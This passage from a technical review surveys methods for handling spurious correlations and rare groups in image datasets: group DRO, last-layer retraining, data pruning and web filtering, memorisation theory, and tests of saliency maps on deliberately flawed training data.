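Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and the other symbols mean the same as in adversarial training. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when that group's loss is high.

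Last-layer retraining leaves the initial training unchanged. A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs these features to choose a class. After standard training on Waterbirds, the features describe both the bird and the background, but the last layer gives the background too much weight. Developers therefore freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer on an equal number of held-out images from each group.

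The table gives worst-group accuracy from two comparisons. The first four rows come from Idrissi and colleagues, and the last three come from *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Discarding common images | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Upsampling rare images | 87.6 | 84.3 |
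| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Standard training on Waterbirds scores 60.0, 74.9 or 85.5 percent depending on the study, a wider range than the gap between any two remedies. Much of this variation probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (labelled images set aside for choosing settings). When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell by 15.6 points, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

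In their comparison, the differences on Waterbirds between the three remedies that use group labels are small enough that they could be due to chance. Discarding images is by far the fastest, averaging 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO. But on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for "contradiction", discarding examples reached 68.9 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 78.0 percent for group DRO.

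### Why large networks can defeat reweighting

Upweighting and group DRO lose much of their effect once a network fits every training image, because the loss of every group is then close to zero and increasing its weight has little effect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO to this point, worst-group accuracy was 76.9 percent on Waterbirds and 41.1 percent on CelebA, where standard training gave the same result. A strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents a perfect fit, raised these figures to 84.6 and 86.7 percent.

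The penalty helps only with group DRO. Under standard training, it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 percent. A network that cannot fit all the training images gets the lowest average loss by fitting the common ones rather than the rare ones.

Even with group DRO and the penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the group whose training accuracy is the least reliable guide to test accuracy.

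Discarding images avoids the problem because it removes the shortcut from the data. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making a network larger lowered worst-group error when it was trained on the reduced set, but raised it when it was trained with reweighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for a network that was trained with reweighting and was too small to memorise its training set. The two networks had almost the same average error.

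### What makes last-layer retraining work

Earlier researchers had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out images seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, but it did not occur on any of their four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. In neural collapse, long training makes the features of all training images in a class nearly identical. The common group would then dominate each class, while held-out images would still show the differences between groups.

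They then varied the ratio of rare to common images from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Retraining at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as standard training on data with that ratio, and the correlation between the two on Waterbirds was above 0.9.

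The earlier gains therefore have a simpler explanation. On Waterbirds, researchers took the held-out images from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA, they started with a network that an unsuitable balancing method had weakened.

The choice of balancing method matters more when training the whole network than when retraining only the last layer. Hill and colleagues compared discarding, upsampling and upweighting for developers who know each image's class but not its group, and so can balance only the classes. When they trained the whole network, discarding images did substantial harm on Waterbirds, while upsampling and upweighting did so on CelebA. The group sizes may explain the result on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, to match the waterbirds, leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and the background still predicts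 the label 95 percent of the time. When Hill and colleagues retrained only the last layer, all three methods could match the best class-balanced network. A developer with few group labels should therefore use them for the held-out set.

### Dividing a data budget among groups

Balancing the groups exactly is not always best. Qiao and colleagues used a small set of images with known groups to adjust the weight of each held-out image before retraining the model's last layer. In their best models, the rare groups had gained weight, but the groups' total weights were still unequal.

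Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked which mixtures work as well as exact balance. Their theory treats the bird and the background as two noisy signals with strengths $m_1$ and $m_2$. A linear classifier gives the background a weight $\tau$ relative to the bird, and has a bias $b$ towards one class. Its accuracy on a group is

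$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau m_2 + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $s$ is $+1$ if the background matches the bird and $-1$ if it does not, and $y$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other.

With both strengths equal to 2, balanced data give $\tau = 0$ and $b = 0$, and accuracy is 92.1 percent in every group. If a slight imbalance raises $\tau$ to 0.1, accuracy becomes 93.9 percent where the background matches and 89.7 percent where it does not, an average of 91.8 percent. In Pan and colleagues' calculations, a tenth of all mixtures had an average at least this high. A small departure from balance therefore lowers average accuracy only slightly, though accuracy in the worst group can fall several times as much.

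Some very unequal mixtures do not reduce accuracy in this model. If 90 percent of landbirds and 90 percent of waterbirds are on land, the background gives no information about the bird, so $\tau$ is zero. If the two classes are also equally common, $b$ is zero too, and every group has the same accuracy as with balanced data. A real network would still need enough images of birds on water to learn from.

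To test the theory, Pan and colleagues composed new Waterbirds images and trained networks on 343 mixtures. They varied the share of waterbirds on water, the share of landbirds on land, and the ratio between the two classes, using seven values for each. The best tenth of the mixtures averaged 95.9 to 96.6 percent accuracy across groups, compared with 95.3 percent for exact balance. Choosing the best of 343 single runs exaggerates such differences, so the results are good evidence that other mixtures can match exact balance but weaker evidence that they can beat it.

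The formula also gives the direction in which a small change to the mixture raises average accuracy fastest. Pan and colleagues started from three lopsided mixtures and changed each one either in this direction or straight towards balance, adding the same number of images. After 15 steps, worst-group accuracy on the new Waterbirds images was:

| Starting mixture | Calculated direction (%) | Towards balance (%) |
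|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 | 79.7 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 65.8 |
| 3 | 90.5 | 88.4 |

The calculated direction also did better in all nine comparisons on three other datasets. However, the team chose starting mixtures for which the theory predicted a substantial difference, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

Resampling to a calculated target can work better than exact balance, possibly because it repeats rare images less often. In one set of 9,000 images, one class had 1,124 images on one background and 28 on the other, and the second class had 6,404 and 1,444. Upsampling to exact balance used each of the 28 images about 229 times and gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6 percent. Resampling to the calculated target used each about 31 times and gave 54.1 percent. The target groups were unequal, with 5,799 and 857 images in the first class and 6,404 and 811 in the second, but the same background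 made up 87 percent of one class and 89 percent of the other, so the background gave almost no information about the class. Discarding images to reach a similar mixture left only 454 images but gave 84.8 percent. The published figures for discarding images to reach exact balance cannot be right, since they put worst-group accuracy above the average across all groups.

### Shortcuts that nobody has listed

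All these remedies depend on someone knowing that the background is a shortcut, even if only to choose the settings. In Waterbirds, the researchers know this because they put the shortcut there. They can also change only the number of waterbirds on land, so the cause of any change in accuracy is clear. But they cannot learn from such a dataset which groups matter in a real collection, or how rare those groups are. Even the constructed groups are imperfect. Qiao and colleagues show a waterbird whose background mixes land and water, and Hill and colleagues note that some of the dataset's labels are wrong.

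Hidden groups of this kind also occur in medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. The probability that the network scored a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain, and only 0.77 for those without one, who most need the diagnosis. The dataset had no labels for drains, so the team had to label the test images before making this comparison.

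An algorithm can search for unknown shortcuts if the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, because a reliable signal predicts the label in the same way everywhere, while the strength of a shortcut varies. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved that this search can be computationally hard even when the data contain enough information. They constructed data in which a single hidden combination of features predicts the label reliably. Exhaustive search finds it from a manageable number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve another search problem, which they assume without proof to be hard. They base this assumption on the planted clique problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

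In a small experiment, the task was to find the 4 reliable features among 20. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, and it had only 4,845 combinations to check. With 10 reliable features among 1,000, it would have to check about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations.

The hardness result concerns the worst case. Zhou and colleagues place Waterbirds and CelebA among the easier cases, because the shortcut is a simple signal whose relationship with the label changes strongly between environments. This variation matters more than the number of environments. If a shortcut is equally strong in all of them, it can't be detected with any amount of data. In one version of their model, doubling the difference between environments cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter. In their Waterbirds experiments, removing the bias that the environments shared raised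 worst-group accuracy from 68 to 84 percent for standard training and from 79 to 87 percent for group DRO, which narrowed the gap between the two methods from 11 percentage points to 3.

### Shortcuts learned from a few images

Most Waterbirds images fit the shortcut and only a few break it, but a shortcut can also appear in only a few images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, such as a small square in one corner or faint noise over the whole picture. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a threshold (10 percentage points for MNIST).

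For the strongest noise pattern, three altered images among 50,000 or 60,000 produced a significant rise on all three datasets, and sometimes one was enough. Patterns that changed the pixels more were easier to learn. Ordinary test accuracy stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 percent across all the MNIST networks, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further once 10 to 100 training images contained it.

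Natural backgrounds can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues took a dataset of objects photographed in six settings, such as autumn scenes or water, and removed every training image with one particular setting. They then put back ten images with that setting, all from the same class. In five of nine trials, the network misclassified significantly more test images with that setting as that class.

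Balancing cannot help if the pattern to balance is unknown. Penalising large weights and adding random noise to the inputs both weakened the learned association, but neither removed it. Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the altered images' influence after training, using incremental retraining, which continues to train the network without those images, and influence functions, applied to the images as a group. Neither of these approximate methods was effective.

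One reason, suggested by their analysis of a linear model, is that the effect of a strong pattern jumps as soon as a tiny share of the training images contain it. Influence functions work best when removing examples changes the model only slightly, so they are unreliable near such a jump. Continued training has a different problem. If the pattern is in a corner that is black in all the remaining images, those pixels are zero, so the gradient for the weights attached to them is also zero. Further training then leaves these weights unchanged, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. Training a new network from scratch avoids both problems, but the developer must first find the three images among 60,000.

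## Pruning and filtering image datasets

Discarding images helped on Waterbirds because the researchers knew each image's group. Most datasets have no group labels, so developers score every image and remove the lowest-ranked ones. Researchers usually call this pruning when the aim is to save computation on a labelled dataset, and filtering when the aim is to remove junk from a raw collection of web images.

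### How the scores rank images

Difficulty scores come from networks trained on the dataset itself. One of the best known, EL2N, measures how wrong a network is about an image early in training:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $y$ is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over several networks. If the networks give a gull by the sea a probability of 0.9 for its label, "waterbird", the error is $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and the score is 0.14. If they give a gull in a ploughed field a probability of 0.1, the score is 1.27. Another difficulty score, the forgetting score, is the number of times a network misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly. Developers normally discard the images with low scores because they assume easy images are redundant.

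For captioned web images, the score can be the similarity between a CLIP model's embeddings of the image and its caption. A photo of a gull scores high with the caption "gull on a beach" and low with a file name as its caption. A well-captioned image may also score low if the CLIP model represents its subject poorly.

A third kind of score measures how far an image's embedding is from reference points. Developers may keep the web images whose embeddings are closest to those of a curated seed set. They may instead cluster a dataset's own embeddings and keep the images furthest from the cluster centres, because images near a centre have many near-copies.

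### Hard examples or easy ones

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked how much training data could be pruned using a good ranking of the examples. Test error usually falls so slowly with more data that reducing it from 3 to 2 percent may take ten times as many examples. Sorscher and colleagues suspected that most of the extra examples were redundant.

Their theory uses a simple linear classifier. Each input $x$ is a list of $N$ random numbers, and a hidden vector $T$ determines its label, $y = \mathrm{sign}(T \cdot x)$. A briefly trained probe with weights $J$ gives each example a margin, $m = J \cdot (y x)$. An example with a small margin lies close to the probe's boundary between the classes and is therefore hard. The developer keeps a fraction of the examples, chosen by margin, and trains a new classifier on them.

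When data is plentiful, keeping the hard examples works best. For example, if the task is to find a threshold between 0 and 1 from 1,000 labelled numbers, only the closest number on each side limits where the threshold can be, and the other 998 add no information.

When data is scarce, easy examples are better. Hard examples determine the exact position of a boundary, but a learner with little data has not yet found the boundary's general direction. A crude learner that averages the vectors $yx$ illustrates this. If $T$ has length 1 and the ranking is perfect, this average's component along $T$ equals the mean margin, which is 0.80 for random examples, 0.32 for the hardest half and 1.27 for the easiest half. With 200 examples of 200 numbers each, the random error in the other directions has a length of about 1 in all three cases. The learner then misclassifies 29 percent of new inputs after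 training on random examples, 40 percent after training on hard ones and 21 percent after training on easy ones.

In the theory, if the share of data kept stays fixed as the dataset grows, the error eventually goes back to falling slowly. If the share keeps shrinking, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, but only if the ranking is accurate. When the probe's direction is wrong by 10 degrees, reducing the share of a large dataset kept below 24 percent brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

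For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best examples to keep also switched from easy to hard as the dataset grew. On ImageNet, which its builders had already curated, pruning could remove only a modest share of the images. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores for choosing which images to remove, and only a few could cut about 20 percent of them without reducing accuracy. Their own cluster-based score was among the best and needed no labels.

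They also tested robustness on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. A network trained on all of ImageNet averaged 58.2 percent. Removing the easiest 30 percent of the training images gave 57.8 percent and removing the easiest half gave 56.0 percent, while removing the hardest half gave 49.8 percent. Small differences mean little, since removing the easiest 20 percent gave a worse result than removing the easiest 30 percent.

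### When random removal wins

In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) tested EL2N and the forgetting score by pruning until almost no training images were left. About 90 percent of MNIST and 40 percent of CIFAR-10 could be removed with little loss, but at those levels the scores beat random removal by only about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less on MNIST. At the most extreme levels of pruning, random removal beat both scores, whether they were used to keep the easiest images or the hardest. Keeping the easiest worked better than keeping the hardest, as Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts.

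The likely reason is that an image is redundant only while similar images remain in the dataset. If a dataset has ten nearly identical photographs of a gull, the model can do without any one of them, so all ten get a low score and a developer who prunes by score deletes them all. Randomly removing 90 percent of the dataset leaves one of the ten on average. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) likewise argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30 percent of a dataset or less.

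Freese and Theunissen then corrupted 30 percent of the training labels at random. Accuracy collapsed as they pruned the lowest-scoring images first, because the mislabeled images had high scores and stayed in the dataset longest. When they removed the highest-scoring images first instead, accuracy initially rose. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as a ranking that used knowledge of which labels were wrong. The experiment covers only two scores, small datasets and uniform noise, and it measures average accuracy, which would barely change if pruning removed rare images.

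### Rare images and wrong labels look alike

The gull in the ploughed field, one of the most valuable images in the dataset, has an EL2N score of 1.27. A gull by the sea that a volunteer has mislabelled "landbird" has the same score, because the network gives both images' labels a probability of 0.1. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare kinds as statistically indistinguishable during training.

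Whether to delete high-scoring images depends on how common wrong labels are. In a set of 10,000 images, 500 of them rare, a score might rank every rare or mislabelled image above the rest. If 30 percent of labels are wrong, deleting all the high-scoring images removes 3,000 errors and 350 correctly labelled rare images. If 0.5 percent are wrong, about the rate in CIFAR-10, it removes 50 errors and nearly 500 correctly labelled rare images.

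*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of many distinct kinds of example, a few common and most rare. Feldman argued that the training data cannot determine how to label the rarest cases, since a learner may be unable to predict the label of a kind it has never seen.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs. There are 100 rare kinds of bird photograph, each making up one in 1,000 of all photographs, and 1,000 extremely rare kinds, each making up one in 100,000. On average, about 37 of the rare kinds and 10 of the extremely rare kinds will appear exactly once in the training set. Memorising the 37 raises accuracy on new photographs by up to 3.7 percentage points, while memorising the other 10 gains almost nothing. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two groups, so it can get the benefit only by memorising all 47.

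Feldman proved a general version of this result. If $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any learner can achieve, the expected error of a learner $A$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \,\mathbb{E}[u_A], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $u_A$ is the number of one-off training examples that $A$ fails to fit, $n$ is the size of the training set, and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The ratio $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once, which is about 0.0008 in the illustration. Feldman also worked out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, in which the $k$th most common kind is $1/k$ as frequent as the most common one. About 17 percent of the examples are then one-offs, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds $0.47/n$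 to its error. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't memorise them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, although the best possible error is only about 15 percent.

The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a one-off example's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should memorise it, even though some of these labels will be wrong. If a mislabelled example is of a common kind, the learner can instead infer the right label from similar examples. Automatic label cleaning should therefore work best on ordinary images, but Paleka and Sanyal found that people mostly mislabel unusual ones. Each wrong label that a network memorises can also make nearby inputs vulnerable to attack.

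This matters more in practice when the rare kinds are more isolated. A network that can recognise a gull in a field from what it learned about other gulls has less need to memorise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features.

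### Tracing predictions to training images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by estimating which training images each test prediction depends on. They defined the influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ as the difference that $i$ makes to the probability of a correct answer:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\,j \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ in training}\,] - \Pr[\,j \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ left out}\,]$$

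An image's memorisation score measures how much training on that image improves a model's accuracy on it. Measuring this by leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 percent of the images. About 70 percent of the networks were therefore trained on any given image and 30 percent were not, so the same networks could be used to estimate the score of every image.

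This method also partly solves the problem that near-copies hide each other's influence. Of the networks trained without one near-copy, 30 percent also lack the other. If either copy is enough for a network to recognise a test image, each gets an influence of about 0.3 instead of zero.

On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang then found 1,641 ImageNet pairs in which a memorised training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended this strongly on only one training image.

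Feldman and Zhang checked these estimates directly by retraining on CIFAR-100 without the influential images, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Nearly all of this drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent. This is strong evidence that networks need particular training images to classify particular rare cases. However, it somewhat overstates the benefit in real use, because the pairs with influence above 0.4, less than a fifth of the total, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session.

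The pairs are explanations that a person can check, because most of them show an obvious visual resemblance. They also help with curation by providing information that a difficulty score lacks. If a memorised image helps the network recognise other images of its class, it is probably a rare case worth keeping. If it helps with none, it may be mislabelled and a person should look at it, though it could also be a useful image with no similar images in the test set.

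The main obstacle to computing memorisation scores is the training time. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer. This was 720 times as fast, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full training. The last layer used features from a network already trained on every image, so most of the memorisation had happened in the earlier layers.

### Weak classes and attacks after pruning

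Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation will harm underrepresented groups most. Pruning can have a similar effect by removing the examples a model would have to memorise. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning by any of the scores they tested made ImageNet's classes less equal in size, so they kept at least half as many images in each class as equal pruning would have kept. When they applied this minimum and kept 80 percent of the data overall, the hardest classes lost only slightly more accuracy than the others.

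Without a safeguard, pruning can remove entire classes from a dataset. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) studied dynamic uncertainty, a score that measures how much a network's confidence in the correct label varies during training. On CIFAR-100, pruning by this score gave one network arguably the best average accuracy of any method in the study, but when only 10 percent of the images were kept, some classes had none left.

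An alternative pruning method sets a quota for each class and then removes images at random within it. The fraction of images kept in each class is proportional to a preliminary model's error rate on that class, so a class with 60 percent accuracy keeps four times the fraction that a class with 90 percent accuracy does. Pruning half of CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8 to 45.4 percent, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

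A toy problem shows why the random choice matters. Two equally common classes have centres at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8 percent of the narrow class and 12.1 percent of the wide one. Keeping half as many examples of the narrow class as of the wide one, chosen at random, moves the best threshold so that it misclassifies 9.1 percent of each class. Using a score to remove the examples nearest each centre also takes more from the narrow class, but it leaves the region where the classes overlap unchanged, so the threshold hardly moves.

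*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. Its own method, also called RCAP, chooses a new subset in every epoch. It takes more images from classes with a high total loss, and favours high-loss images within each class. It also caps each image's loss to avoid repeatedly choosing mislabelled images. These are the results for training on 10 percent of the images at a time, on CIFAR-100 and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose 13 classes range from 381 to 196,613 images.

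| Method | CIFAR-100 average (%) | CIFAR-100 worst class (%) | iNaturalist average (%) | iNaturalist worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 77.85 | 55.00 | 83.62 | 69.66 |
| Fixed subset by score (TDDS) | 40.98 | 5.33 | 63.19 | 0.00 |
| Fixed subset with class quotas | 29.99 | 11.00 | 78.32 | 65.14 |
| New random subset each epoch | 66.59 | 35.33 | 70.34 | 0.69 |
| RCAP | 70.92 | 48.33 | 82.97 | 68.49 |

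Random removal is thus unsafe when some classes are very small, though class quotas largely solve that problem. The last two methods have an advantage in the CIFAR-100 comparison because they select a new subset each epoch, so the model sees far more than 10 percent of the images during training. Such methods save computation but do not produce a smaller dataset.

Training on a fixed half of ImageNet chosen by the pruning method TDDS, rather than on all the images, lowered average accuracy from 84.5 to 78.8 percent and accuracy on the worst class from 20.7 percent to zero. Each class has only 50 test images, so 20.7 percent is about ten images, and small differences between methods in worst-class accuracy are unreliable.

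Pruning by score can also make models more robust to attacks. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues, 2025) removed a quarter of CIFAR-10 before adversarial training with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 47.95 percent after random removal and 52.26 percent after removal by dynamic uncertainty, the same score that had emptied whole classes of CIFAR-100. The paper also removed half of 2 million generated images, using scores estimated from a model trained on real ones, but there the advantage over random removal was only 0.43 points. Choosing images carefully seems to matter less when a generator can supply plenty of them, though the estimated scores were also less accurate.

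### Filtering the web

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that fixes the model, the training code and the number of samples seen, so that entrants compete only on the choice of data. Its largest version offers a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. The team downloaded 16.8 billion pairs, then removed about 19 percent as unsafe and took out near-copies of test images. Because the number of samples seen is fixed, an entrant who keeps a quarter of the pool trains on each pair four times. The score is the average result on 38 tests, including six shifted versions of ImageNet.

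DataComp's best filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool and produced DataComp-1B, a dataset of 1.4 billion image-text pairs. A CLIP model trained on it reached 79.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 75.5 percent for OpenAI's original and 73.1 percent for a model trained on 2.3 billion LAION pairs. All three models had the same design and used the same amount of computation. A larger LAION model trained with nine times as much computation still scored lower, at 78.5 percent.

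The best filter depends on the test used to evaluate the model. Li and colleagues got their highest ImageNet accuracy by training on the best-matched 40 percent of their web images, but training on the top 80 percent gave the best results at matching photographs with captions. A developer who tunes a filter on ImageNet may therefore discard images needed for another use.

To choose training images for DINOv2, Meta's developers searched a large pool of web images for those with embeddings most similar to images in several much smaller, curated seed collections, including ImageNet. After removing near-duplicates, they had 142 million images, and the model trained on them achieved strong results on altered ImageNet photographs. The method needs no captions or labels, but it can only find more of what the seed collections already contain. If the collections show few meals, houses or clothes from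 some part of the world, web photographs of these will tend to rank low, regardless of their quality.

Language filters can have the same effect. Li and colleagues started with a source of over 10 billion pairs in more than 100 languages and kept only the 3.4 billion in English. That removed about two thirds of the data before any quality scoring, and most of the lost images must come from places where people write captions in other languages. ImageNet accuracy is a poor check for such losses because its test photographs are not labeled by region or culture. Developers need test images with those labels, just as the collapsed-lung study needed labels for chest drains.

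## Explanations of models trained on deliberately flawed data

An explanation of a trained model might reveal a flaw in its training data even when the developer has no labels for region, background or chest drains. For example, a saliency map that highlights the water behind every gull would suggest that the training data lacks photographs of gulls on land. Researchers have tested this by deliberately damaging training data, training a network on it and checking whether the network's saliency maps reveal the damage.

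### How gradient saliency maps work

The simplest saliency map uses the same calculation as training. During training, backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change with each parameter. For a saliency map, the parameters stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels. If $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the value of the map at pixel $i$ is

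$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A derivative of 3 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.03. In a linear model, the derivatives are the weights, so the map is the same for every image. In a neural network, they vary from image to image because different images activate different units.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. They can also miss important pixels, because the gradient is close to zero once the score has levelled off. Several variants are meant to correct these problems. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does much the same but averages the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided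 backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each layer of the backward pass, and its maps are unusually sharp.

### Training on shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied a data randomisation test to these methods. They randomly shuffled all the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks on them until the networks fitted more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. They then computed maps for the same test images from these networks and from networks trained on the true labels. As in the earlier experiments with random labels on CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels could only memorise, so a map that reflects what a network has learned should look very different for the two kinds of network.

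The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, many pixels switched between counting for and against the answer, but the digit remained clearly visible. Someone who saw only these maps could easily mistake them for those of a properly trained network.

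A companion test replaced the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

Part of the reason is that some saliency maps multiply the gradient by the input image. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, and the remaining pixels form the shape of the digit. The structure of the network also contributes. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the map traces outlines even without training. An ordinary edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced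 pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

Failing the label-shuffling test can rule out an explanation method, but passing it is weak evidence that the method will detect realistic faults. Shuffling every label removes the relationship between inputs and labels, whereas most real datasets have a few wrong labels or one misleading background.

### A planted background and flipped labels

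*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) uses bird and dog photographs with planted faults of this more realistic kind. The researchers first pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 percent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

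They then compared the maps of 15 methods with two ideal maps, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first ideal map marked the whole background evenly and left out the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second ideal map weighted the background by the method's own map of the same scene without an animal, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The team concluded that the maps exposed the shortcut. However, these scores do not show whether the methods would also highlight the background for a network that ignored it. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82 on the second comparison, although much of what a network has learned barely affects its maps.

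The second fault was label noise. The team flipped 10 percent of the training labels and compared the map of each mislabelled image with its map from a network trained on the correct label. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so a developer looking at the maps would probably not notice which images were mislabelled.

This is unsurprising because a map shows where the evidence is, not whether the answer is right. A network that has memorised the label "dog" for an image of a gull may still respond mainly to the gull. In a two-class classifier with one output, the gradient for "dog" is the gradient for "bird" with its sign reversed, so a map of absolute values is the same for both answers.

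However, two maps with a high SSIM can still differ in detail. Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained on clothes and one trained on digits, and compared their gradient maps for the same pictures of clothes. The SSIM was 0.70, but the pixel rankings were uncorrelated. The maps of mislabelled images may therefore differ in ways the eye cannot see.

The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

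| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
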